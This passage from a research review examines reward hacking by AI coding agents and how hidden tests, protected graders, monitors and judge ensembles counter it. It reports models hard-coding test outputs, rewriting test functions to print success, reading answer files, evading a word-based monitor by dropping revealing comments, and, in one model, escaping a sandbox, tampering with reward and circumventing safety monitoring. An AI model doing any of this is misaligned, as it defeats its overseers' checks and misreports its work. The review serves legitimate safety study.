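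A few programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C "compiler" that looks up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| SQL database with a separate handler per feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler, built outside the benchmark | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

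Codex made the lookup table by running the visible test programs through the compiler already installed on the machine and storing the results in 2,900 lines of code. Its "compiler" recognises each program and prints the stored output. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, but the outer program dropped it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. The genuine compiler scored 43% on the hidden tests and the lookup table scored 0%, so selecting by hidden score would have kept the genuine one. The probability model predicts this effect for special-casing.

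Deliberate exploits like this were rare, however. The database is more typical. Each of its handlers works on its own, but they share no information, so the grouping code can't find a column that a join has just added. Much of the gap comes from careless or incomplete engineering like this, though Zhao and colleagues count all of it as reward hacking. A hidden suite gives such work a lower score only because it was designed to test something that the visible suite doesn't.

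Claude's C Compiler is a useful check on the measure. Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, guided by a standard suite of C programs. Nobody tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests, so gaming them can't explain its gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of that gap comes from invalid programs that it accepts and should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. Some of the gap on this task therefore reflects a harder, broader hidden suite, and a gap above zero is weak evidence of gaming.

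Zhao and colleagues also tried showing agents more tests, including ones that combine features. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly moved on several other tasks. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can build the combined feature but had no signal to do so, and can backfire when the combination is hard to get right. A trainer who hides tests therefore also loses whatever guidance those tests would have given the agent.

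### Hidden tests as a way to catch cheats

A trainer could also use hidden tests to flag submissions that may need review because they pass every visible test but fail a hidden one. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried this in *EVILGENIE* on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder where it could edit the problem, a file of test cases and the script that ran them. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. The agents were Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

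The alarm flagged 14 submissions. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning partial solutions that happen to suit the tests, for example by searching exhaustively on small inputs and printing 0 for every large one. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. The alarm missed three of Claude Code's heuristics because they passed all the hidden tests, and it missed some hard-coded solutions because they covered so few cases that they failed the visible tests.

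A judge model that read the problem and the submitted code did better. On problems with clear statements, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. Gabor and colleagues conclude that adding hidden tests to the judge helped very little. However, the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers mainly reviewed submissions that some method had already flagged, so a hack that fooled every method would probably have counted as honest. The programs were also short competition solutions. On ImpossibleBench, Claude judges caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

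The hidden tests did poorly partly because Gabor and colleagues drew them at random from the same suite as the visible ones. A heuristic that exploits a gap in that suite passes both the visible and the hidden tests, as the formula for correlated tests would suggest. SpecBench's hidden tests reveal more because their designers wrote them to check something different from the visible tests.

However, the hidden tests were better at denying cheats reward than at catching them. On clearly stated problems, no hard-coded solution passed all the hidden tests. Missing a hard-coded solution that fails the visible tests does little harm in training, because it gets no reward anyway. The main weakness is the heuristics that passed every test, since a trainer using these tests would have rewarded them in full.

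Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests reject some answers the problem statement allows. One asks for a pair of numbers. For the input 1, any pair (A, 1) with a positive integer A is correct, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. No agent did so on more than 2.1% of the clearly stated problems. Hiding such a test would stop the hard-coding, but an honest solver would still fail because it could not guess the expected number.

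### Protecting the files around the grader

Agents can exploit more than tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) ran 13 models, the newest from late 2025, on long tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the baseline environment, the agent's workspace contains checking scripts and leftover metadata, which Thaman considers common practice. Thaman then added four protections, separately and together, and counted the runs in which the logs showed an exploit.

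| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.5% |
| Random file names or tokens in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| A check that the agent really carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Metadata and other unneeded files removed | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, with protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each protection independently removed its own share of exploits, about 1.3% of runs would still contain one. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 0.8%, so no single protection seems to make the others redundant.

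Unlike hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench, this protection had almost no effect on performance. Agents completed 83.2% of tasks in the baseline environment and 82.8% in the protected one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is probably because agents never needed the removed files to solve the tasks honestly. In one task, the agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. In the baseline environment, o3 listed the directory, found a metadata file with the answers and copied them. Without that file, it searched the log and solved the task. SWE-bench tests, by contrast, contain information that an honest programmer can use.

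Part of the drop follows from the definition, as it does in ImpossibleBench, because reading the metadata counts as an exploit and is impossible when the file is absent. Thaman also uses fixed rules to find exploits in the logs, which can miss new kinds, and calls the reported rates lower bounds.

One of Thaman's results suggests that secrecy can even encourage shortcuts. When tasks form a chain, exploit rates rise sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Thaman attributes this to agents being more tempted to cut corners when they can't verify their own work. That may be right, but longer chains are also harder, and each model ran only five chains of each length. Elsewhere in the benchmark, making the tasks harder was enough to raise exploit rates, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In ImpossibleBench,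 by contrast, agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand a difficult code base before it can cheat in it.

Thaman's sandbox has no network access. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from scratch, normally blocks the internet too, but its developers allowed access in one experiment. Although the instructions still prohibited cheating, a panel of judge models flagged cheating on 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code. The developers found the judges unreliable and kept the block.

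Low rates for older models may not hold for current ones. *CheatBench* (2026) plants clues to the answer in the environment. On tasks such as protein design and locating photographs, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash found more of these clues than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and acted on more of the ones they found. None of these is a programming task, but the results suggest that newer agents will more often find an answer left somewhere obscure in a sandbox.

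### Finished models and policies in training

All of these experiments change the environment but not the model. When o3 found no metadata and searched the log instead, it was using habits from an earlier training run, and the experiment didn't alter them. Hiding tests during training would also change which habits the updates reinforce. The policy might stop special-casing, but it might also learn to look for other leaks, as Qwen3-Coder-Next did when it reconnected to GitHub, or get good at guessing what test writers expect. A near-zero cheating rate in a finished model is consistent with any of these outcomes.

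DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, exploited Thaman's tasks in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which shares that base but was trained mainly to imitate examples, did so in 0.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding tests during training either, because the models differ in all their later training and the comparison doesn't vary how much of the graders either could see. Measuring that effect would require training two copies of the same model, one with the tests open and one with them hidden, and then giving both the same access during evaluation.

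## Training experiments with exploitable and protected graders

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, ran nearly this comparison, but varied whether the policy could rewrite its grader rather than whether it could read the tests. They trained two copies of each of two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. Code earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. Only one copy of each model could replace `run_tests()`, the function that runs the tests, with its own version, and no prompt suggested doing so.

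After training, Wu and Tang gave both copies this access on new problems and counted how often each copy used it to cheat. They then removed the access and counted how many problems each copy solved.

| Model | Grader during training | Cheats when it can rewrite the grader | Solves the problem when it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Protected | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Rewritable | 99.9% | 1.2% |
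| Llama-3.2-3B | Protected | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rewritable | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The copies trained with protected graders rarely cheated even when they could, so protection affected what the models learned as well as what they could exploit during training. These copies were also better at the actual task.

None of the copies saw the tests during training. Their prompts contained only the problem description and the function's signature, and the tests stayed in the evaluation environment. Hiding the tests gave no protection when the policy could replace the function that ran them.

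### Why the exploit returned after failing

With a rewritable grader, training went through the same three phases in all five random seeds for both models. In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts replaced the test function but earned no extra reward, because they wrote plausible tests that their own solutions failed. The policies then went back to solving the problems honestly. From about step 25 they rewrote the function again, this time with versions that just printed a success message, and these soon dominated.

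Wu and Tang attribute the return to cheating to a shortage of reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase before cheating returned.

Hidden tests that check unstated conventions also make reward harder to earn honestly, which could make a policy more likely to exploit any remaining leak. This is an extrapolation from Wu and Tang's result, since they didn't vary the quality of the tests.

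They also tried leaving the grader rewritable and discounting the reward of suspicious rollouts. For this they wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, such as closing support tickets with or without fixing the problem, and computed the average difference between the model's internal states on the two kinds of sentence. Rollouts whose states pointed further in the "shortcut" direction got less reward. The better version of this method reduced cheating to 24.9% for Phi-4-mini and 15.1% for Llama, with 12.0% and 5.1% of problems solved. Protecting the grader did better on both measures for both models. (The paper describes taking the state at the end of the prompt, which is the same for all rollouts on a problem, so it's unclear how the score tells those rollouts apart.)

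### Finding the loophole in the first place

Wu and Tang adapted their environment from an earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The prompt names `run_tests()` but doesn't say that a submission can replace it. A submission earns reward for passing whichever version of the function runs, plus a little for correct formatting. The original tests serve as the true measure of success.

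Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers, which is about one attempt every four training steps at 256 answers per step. This was enough for the model to discover the loophole within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, about 79% of its answers on the evaluation problems passed only its own replacement tests. Another 14% were correct but replaced the function anyway. Copies trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time, but their prompt also left out the function's name, so the loophole wasn't the only difference.

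Other Qwen models were much harder to train into reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed grader. A secure grader checks whether the solutions are actually correct. The researchers trained mainly the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, using many variations of the method. These models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself, and part of that gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed graders missed.

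EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. To check this, it fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to hack, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B found about 35% of the new exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, while Qwen used fewer than 5%.

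The number of exploits probably matters too. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, the same trick worked on every problem, so each lucky success made the next one more likely. With 26 tricks, what the policy learns from a success on one problem often doesn't work on the next. A training run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that the grader is secure, because the policy may just not have found the loophole yet.

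A policy can learn its first hacks from earlier training data. In the Countdown-Code environment, including hacks in 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough for hacking to return during reinforcement learning. Trainers who fine-tune on solutions from a stronger model should therefore check them for hacks before reinforcement learning begins.

### Rewarding only the visible test

The loopholes so far involve tampering with the grader, but special-casing needs only the ability to read a test. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on short Python problems where the prompt shows one test and the others stay hidden. Their reward, leaving out a small charge for long code, is

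reward = R − λψ,

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible test and 0 otherwise. A monitor reads the model's internal states and produces ψ, its estimate between 0 and 1 that the program takes a shortcut. The weight λ sets how much that estimate costs, so λ = 0 means training without any penalty for cheating.

The hidden tests don't affect the reward. Jiang and colleagues use them only to measure whether the programs really work, and after 120 steps on ten seeds per setting the results were:

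| Outcome | λ = 0 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds that pass the visible test but mostly fail the full suite | 7 | 2 |
| Seeds that solve almost nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Remaining seeds | 1 | 7 |
| Average share of problems that pass the full suite | 1.2% | 28.5% |

In the seven hacking seeds without a penalty, the policies passed the visible test on 90–100% of the 60 evaluation problems and the full suite on one problem. The remaining seed passed the visible test on five problems and the full suite on none, but it counts as "alive and honest" under the paper's criteria because the gap between its two scores is small.

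The penalty for long code may have encouraged the cheating. It is only 0.003 per 100 characters, but a program that prints a stored answer is usually shorter than one that computes it. When all eight rollouts on a problem pass, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, so the update favours the shorter programs.

If the full suite had determined the reward, programs like those in the seven seeds would have earned it on about one problem in 60 instead of nearly all of them. Hiding the tests would therefore have removed almost all of the reward from exploitation. But Jiang and colleagues didn't train a copy on the full suite, so we can't tell from their results what the policy would have learned instead.

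### How large a penalty has to be

Jiang and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen3-8B, on programming-contest problems. The model could read the tests but not edit them, and had up to three attempts with feedback. They told the model in the prompt that a program that recognised the example inputs and printed the expected outputs would count as success. Special-casing therefore didn't break any instruction, so the high cheating rates in these runs are weak evidence of how often a model would do this against its user's wishes.

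The permissive prompt greatly increased special-casing. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in about 22% of rollouts with that prompt and in 0.9% with a neutral one. When the tests were editable, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" did not reduce the rate. It was 19.5% without the phrase and 16.3% under the original prompt, so being able to edit the tests was enough to elicit shortcuts.

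Training without a penalty produced policies that cheated in more than 80% of their passing solutions. With λ at 2 or 10, the new monitor reduced this share to 1–5%, and honest passes rose from at most 8% of attempts to 27–32%. Honest solutions that also passed the hidden tests, a stricter measure, rose from 3–6% of attempts to 16–17%, so many programs that looked honest were still wrong. The monitor added little computation because it reuses internal states that the model computes anyway while writing the code.

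Small penalties worked badly, mostly because a successful cheat still received a higher reward than a failure. At λ = 0.5, the monitor gave successful cheats an average score of 0.88 and failed rollouts 0.16, so a successful cheat received an average reward of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56 and a failed rollout received −0.08. Some of the training problems had deliberately wrong visible tests that no program could pass without cheating, so cheating remained the best choice on them.

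With these scores, an honest failure earns more than a cheat only if λ is greater than 1/(0.88 − 0.16), or about 1.4. This threshold is rough because the scores change during training. At λ = 1, about 30% of passing solutions were cheats over the first 120 steps, but cheating had disappeared in the runs that continued to steps 260–360.

Hidden tests never impose this kind of penalty, because a program that special-cases test inputs scores zero, the same as a genuine attempt with a bug.

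Jiang and colleagues found that monitors trained only on successful exploits were often bad at recognising failed attempts. When the agent could edit the tests, some monitors rated failed cheats as less suspicious than honest work. A trainer who wants to discourage attempts to cheat has to label them as cheating whether or not they succeed.

### Learning to evade a grader it never sees

One of the weaker monitors in these experiments provides the most direct evidence that a policy can learn about a hidden grader. The monitor scored the words in the finished program, and the prompt did not mention it. It worked well at first, largely because cheating programs tended to contain comments that named the shortcut. In the original collection, 93% of the cheating solutions written under read-only tests had such a comment.

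Once the word-based score became a penalty, the policy stopped writing such comments. By step 240, the monitor was ranking cheating programs as more honest than honest ones. Between steps 121 and 240, it gave 339 of 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5, and cheating returned to 46% of passing training rollouts. The rewards alone were enough for the policy to learn what the monitor penalized. Most of this cheating came from a few seeds, so the result isn't inevitable.

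How easily a policy can evade a monitor depends on what the monitor measures. Another simple monitor, which also checked whether visible test values appeared in the code, remained effective over 240 steps. It is harder for a policy to special-case tests without storing the expected output than to delete a comment. The monitor that read internal states also kept recognising cheats, although nobody was designing attacks against that monitor.

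Penalties can also teach a policy to avoid the task. One monitor worked by asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and reading its internal state at the answer. Late in training with λ = 10, this monitor penalized honest, passing solutions by an average of 1.99, twice the reward for passing, so submitting no program became safer. Empty solutions rose from 41% of evaluation attempts at step 120 to 90% at step 360. Refitting the monitor on more complete labels largely prevented this increase.

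### Attempts continue after the reward is gone

The Qwen3-4B experiment compared two ways to use a monitor. A penalty lowers the reward of any answer that the monitor flags. Screening removes flagged answers from the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages them.

| Monitor | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are hacks | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
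| Probe of internal states, about 80% accurate | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, about 50% accurate | No run learned to hack | Two of three runs learned to hack |

Screening with a perfect monitor works much like an ideal hidden test suite, because no hack can be reinforced. Yet attempts to replace `run_tests()` increased during these runs. An answer that solved the problem and also replaced the function counted as correct and kept its full reward, which reinforced the unnecessary replacement along with the solution. A few full hacks then appeared. In the penalty runs, these attempts increased little or not at all.

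Accuracy alone didn't predict which monitors would work. The probe prevented hacking while misclassifying about one answer in five, but with penalties from a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, one run still learned to hack, bringing the average hacking rate to 15%. The probe may detect something that comes before a hack, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Most runs either avoided hacking or reached rates of 40–60%, so with only three seeds per setting, a single run that hacks changes the average a lot.

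The experimenters also tried inoculation prompting, which meant telling the policy during training that hacking was acceptable, hoping that it wouldn't then hack under ordinary prompts. In some runs the policy hacked little at test time, while in others it learned the behaviour almost completely.

### Honest answers can still teach hacking

An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini went further by removing every hack from the training data. It used small coding problems whose prompts showed the tests, including one that was deliberately wrong, as in ImpossibleBench.

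The experimenters prompted GPT-4o-mini to write solutions that passed the tests, even if it had to special-case them. It special-cased them in 28% of its answers. The experimenters sampled ten answers per problem, kept honest ones, filtered these again with a judge model and checked many by hand. This left 146 examples, each with reasoning followed by an honest program. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples, but replaced the prompt that encouraged hacking with a neutral one.

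After fine-tuning, the model special-cased more often on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same answers with the original prompt left in place made it special-case less. The final programs were honest in both cases, so they alone can't explain the difference.

The reasoning in the filtered examples probably explains this result. The model mentioned the tests in 50% of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one text, it considered adding a condition to work around the incorrect expectation before settling on the correct logic. Fine-tuning without the encouraging prompt taught the model to reason this way without being told to. However, most of the texts weren't especially suspicious, and the experiment didn't test this explanation directly by training on the programs without their reasoning.

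Results for other models suggest that the effect depends on how much a model hacked before training. Training on GPT-4o-mini's filtered answers also increased hacking in GPT-4o, but decreased it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked a lot. If a model already thinks about hacking often, examples that end honestly may mainly teach it not to follow through. Even so, every model hacked more after training with the neutral prompt than after training with the original one.

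This was supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the experimenters think this mechanism almost certainly isn't why leading models hack today. The experiment shows that removing hacks from the rewarded outcomes doesn't necessarily remove the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning with hidden tests could have a similar effect, because an update also reinforces any thoughts about the grader that precede a correct program. Here the encouraging prompt led the model to think about the grader, and with hidden tests the benefit of predicting the tests could do the same.

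### Eighty hackable environments

In 2026, Anthropic studied the opposite case with a much larger model. It ran large-scale reinforcement learning on a checkpoint of an Opus-class model, the size of its large Claude models, using 80 production environments whose graders it knew were exploitable. The aim was to approximate what an ordinary training run might produce without serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

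The resulting model, which Anthropic calls Hacker-Opus, learned more than coding tricks. In simulated security evaluations, it left its sandbox and attacked outside systems to obtain answers, whereas the starting checkpoint never carried out unauthorised attacks. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

The model's written reasoning during this behaviour showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader or in which no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task, and therefore describes it as seeking reward within a single episode.

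A model trained with hackable graders can learn to look for whatever the grader rewards, and then do so in situations unlike those it trained on. This is a stronger reason to stop rewarding exploits than wrong programs alone would be. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix and remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

The comparison with the starting checkpoint does not show how much of the change came from the loopholes. Hacker-Opus also received much more reinforcement learning, which might make a model more persistent and more attentive to scores even with sound graders. Training another copy of the checkpoint for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the effect of the loopholes from that of the extra training. If that copy behaved like the starting checkpoint, closing the loopholes would have prevented the problem.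 If it still reasoned about the grader, even without misbehaving, some of the reward-seeking would have come from something other than the loopholes.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trained the same model once with visible tests and once with hidden tests, and measured grader-directed reasoning in both. Wu and Tang came closest by tracking an internal direction for evaluation awareness, derived from sentences about being tested or judged, alongside the shortcut direction. With a rewritable grader, this measure rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and stayed largely flat in Llama. But the tests were hidden from both copies of each model, and a change in internal states doesn't show whether the policy is reasoning about what its grader rewards. The Qwen3-4B experiment can't provide this comparison either, because its developers switched off the model's extended reasoning.

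The comparison would need at least three copies of a model that writes out its reasoning, all with the same tasks and the same full test suite as the reward:

| Copy | Access to the tests | Task statement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Can read and run them | Original |
| B | Hidden | Original |
| C | Hidden | States every behaviour the tests check |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of hiding the tests, and comparing B with C would show how much grader-directed reasoning comes from having to guess unstated requirements. If B reasons about its grader at least as much as A does, and C does this much less, the likely cause is the reward gained by predicting what the grader checks. If C reasons about its grader as much as B does, the habit must come from something else, such as earlier training.

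The measurement would have to pick out reasoning in which a belief about scoring leads the policy to write something other than what the task asks for, or to choose between two readings of the task. Counting mentions of tests wouldn't be enough, because Copy A would mention them all the time in ordinary debugging. The experiment would also need more than three seeds per copy, because the Qwen3-4B runs often ended at one extreme or the other. All three copies should be tested on the same new tasks with the tests open, as Wu and Tang did with write access.

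## Evidence on randomised and ensembled graders

If a hidden grader never changes, a trick that fools it once can keep working for the rest of training. Trainers can vary a grader in four ways, and a policy would need different knowledge to exploit each one.

| Design | What a policy would need to know to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Generate new test inputs for each rollout | Something that all the generated inputs have in common |
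| Draw one judge or rubric at random | A trick that works on enough of the draws to pay better than honest work |
| Average scores or count votes across judges | An error that most of the judges make, or, with averages, a very large error in one |
| Require every grader to agree | An error that all of them make |

A rubric here is a list of criteria that a judge model uses to check an answer. Most of the training evidence on varied judges and rubrics comes from mathematics, medicine and science rather than coding.

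### New inputs and renamed tasks

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on logic puzzles about trains. Each prompt describes the cars of several trains and marks which go east, and the model has to give a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". One copy's grader checked only whether the rule sorted the given trains correctly, so a policy could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The other copy's grader renamed all the trains and cars before applying the rule, which makes such a list fail but doesn't affect a real rule.

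With the simple grader, the policy's scores under the two graders diverged from about step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming grader, the gap stayed near zero. The prompt asks for a general rule, so the renaming grader doesn't add an unstated requirement. It therefore reduces what the policy can gain by exploiting the grader, without rewarding the policy for predicting unstated requirements.

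This result is weak evidence about randomness, because the policy never sees the new names, and a single fixed renaming would defeat a list of the old names just as well. Renaming also leaves colours and lengths unchanged, so a rule that describes each eastbound train by its cars instead of its name would pass both graders and never show up in the gap. Catching such a rule would require testing it on new trains that follow the same true rule.

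New inputs help only if the generator covers the cases where a shortcut fails. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) gives an example from GPU programming, where the task was to speed up ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test generator produced only positive numbers, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked for the test configuration and returned the input untouched, for a measured speed-up of 374 times. The program also included a genuine implementation for any other configuration. It would have passed a thousand new draws from that generator, but a hidden test with negative inputs exposed the trick. GPT-5.5 was already trained, but a policy in training would be rewarded for doing the same.

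Reinforcement learning on similar tasks has produced tricks that still pass on new inputs for other reasons. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), the policy learned to store an earlier output and return it. A few stored outputs passed on new inputs because they fell within the grader's tolerance for small numerical differences. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes programs that call the library routine they are supposed to replace. Their output is correct on every input, so the grader also has to inspect the code.

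Each new input also needs a correct expected output, which small models often get wrong. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation under the Oracle Problem* (2026) compared their answers with those of accepted programs. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 59% of inputs in one set of problems and 50% in another, which the paper considers too unreliable for a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) therefore uses a model only to write programs that generate inputs, and takes the outputs from human solutions that agree with each other. Some of the accepted inputs still violated a problem's unstated constraints, and a correct program can fail on those inputs.

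Property-based tests check something that should hold for any input, for example that a sorting function returns the same elements it received, so they don't need an exact expected output. *Option-GRPO* (2026) generates such tests from a software library's type annotations and assertions, and uses them as the top level of a training reward. Code that passes them earns 1.0, and code whose output only has the right type earns 0.7. A policy can exploit this reward without predicting any inputs, by writing a simple program that has the tested properties. Even a program that returns a constant of the right type earns 0.7.

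Another option is to train the test generator too. *ATGen* (2025) reports that a coding policy's reward kept rising with tests from its trained generator but stagnated with tests from an older one. This is encouraging, but a successful exploit also raises reward, so the rising reward alone doesn't show that the policy cheated less.

### Drawing rubrics or judges at random

In the theoretical comparison, a trick that fools one grader in three was still worth using on any task the policy solves less than a third of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes a relevant experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained policies on arithmetic with a grader that wrongly accepted answers containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python" and always worked, accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. When a trigger worked only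 half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. This fits the theory, because a policy that can answer most of the problems gets more reward by answering them correctly.

How often the policy finds a trick also matters. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) estimates a judge's exposure by multiplying how often a policy produces a suspicious answer by how often the judge accepts it. In its experiments, a policy learned to exploit a planted loophole over roughly 300 rewarded answers. If randomising the grader cuts the number of rewarded tricks to a third, a run three times as long will produce as many as before.

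Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random drawing most directly. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. At each step, the trainer left a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were:

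| Criteria left out | Medical score, steps 400–600 | Science score, steps 400–600 | Fall in science score from its peak to step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropping criteria helped, but about three quarters of the decline on science questions remained. On medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, and dropping half brought no gain for the smallest model.

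These gains are surprising if a random grader is equivalent to the average of its versions. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropping criteria only rescales the differences between answers. They suggest that the benefit comes from noise, which affects some answers more than others. If the trainer drops each criterion with probability f, the variance in one answer's advantage over its group is

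f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ²,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and δₖ is the answer's lead on it. Compare an answer that leads by 1 on a single criterion with one that leads by 0.1 on each of ten, with all weights equal to 1. Their total leads are the same, but at f = 0.5 the variances are 0.25 and 0.025. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore receives a noisier reward than a broad improvement, which may slow its spread. Yang and colleagues call this an intuition and not an established mechanism. Their averaging result also applies before the algorithm divides each group's rewards by their spread. That spread depends on which criteria remain, so some of the effect could come from there.

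Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it improved scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

A policy can still learn what rubrics usually contain, because that doesn't change from draw to draw. *RubricArmor* (2026) also points out that random dropping doesn't fix defects in the rubric itself.

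There is less evidence on rotating the judge. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, picks the judge's prompt at random for each call so that a policy can't adapt to a fixed one. The judge is mainly for evaluation, though, so this is more a proposed defence than a tested training method. Rotation also achieves little if the judges score work similarly. When the Qwen Team scored web pages written by eight coding models for *The Verification Horizon*, switching between two Qwen judges or between a standard and a strict prompt hardly changed the models' ranking. A policy rewarded by one of these judges would probably do well under the others.

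### Averaging across judges

Ensembles were popular before judge models were, and the early ones combined reward models, which researchers train on human preferences to predict how much people will like an answer. If a policy optimises a reward model too hard, its predicted reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Coste and colleagues (2023) proposed reward-model ensembles to reduce this over-optimisation. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), their work and later experiments confirmed that ensembles often help, especially when the members already differ before fine-tuning.

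Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also found that ensembles of reward models did better than a single reward model but did not end reward hacking, because some errors were common to all the members. This held both in reinforcement learning and when the reward models were used to choose among finished answers. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

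Judge models have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics without an answer key. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge model gave to "Yes" when asked whether each solution's answer was correct. Accuracy first rose above 90%, but in longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy filled its solutions with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

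Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four judges, which were the policy itself, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward curve became smoother, but the policy still found templates that most of the judges scored highly, and accuracy collapsed again. This is stronger evidence against averaging than the same result with a plain average would be, because averaging logarithms gives more weight to a low score from one judge. If three judges put the probability of "Yes" at 0.9 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, a plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to a probability of 0.29.

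Some of the errors that judges share are very simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) traces a collapsed training run to a policy that had stopped solving problems and just wrote openers such as "Solution". The judge in that run, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted these openers, and so did many other strong judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the combined votes of nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against one kind of judge learned adversarial answers that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark graded by judge models. The paper recommends judge ensembles and updated prompts as future work.

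Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the judge in their single-judge setup the correct answers to 1% of the training problems, which largely prevented the collapse. The policy couldn't tell which problems these were, so this worked like a random audit.

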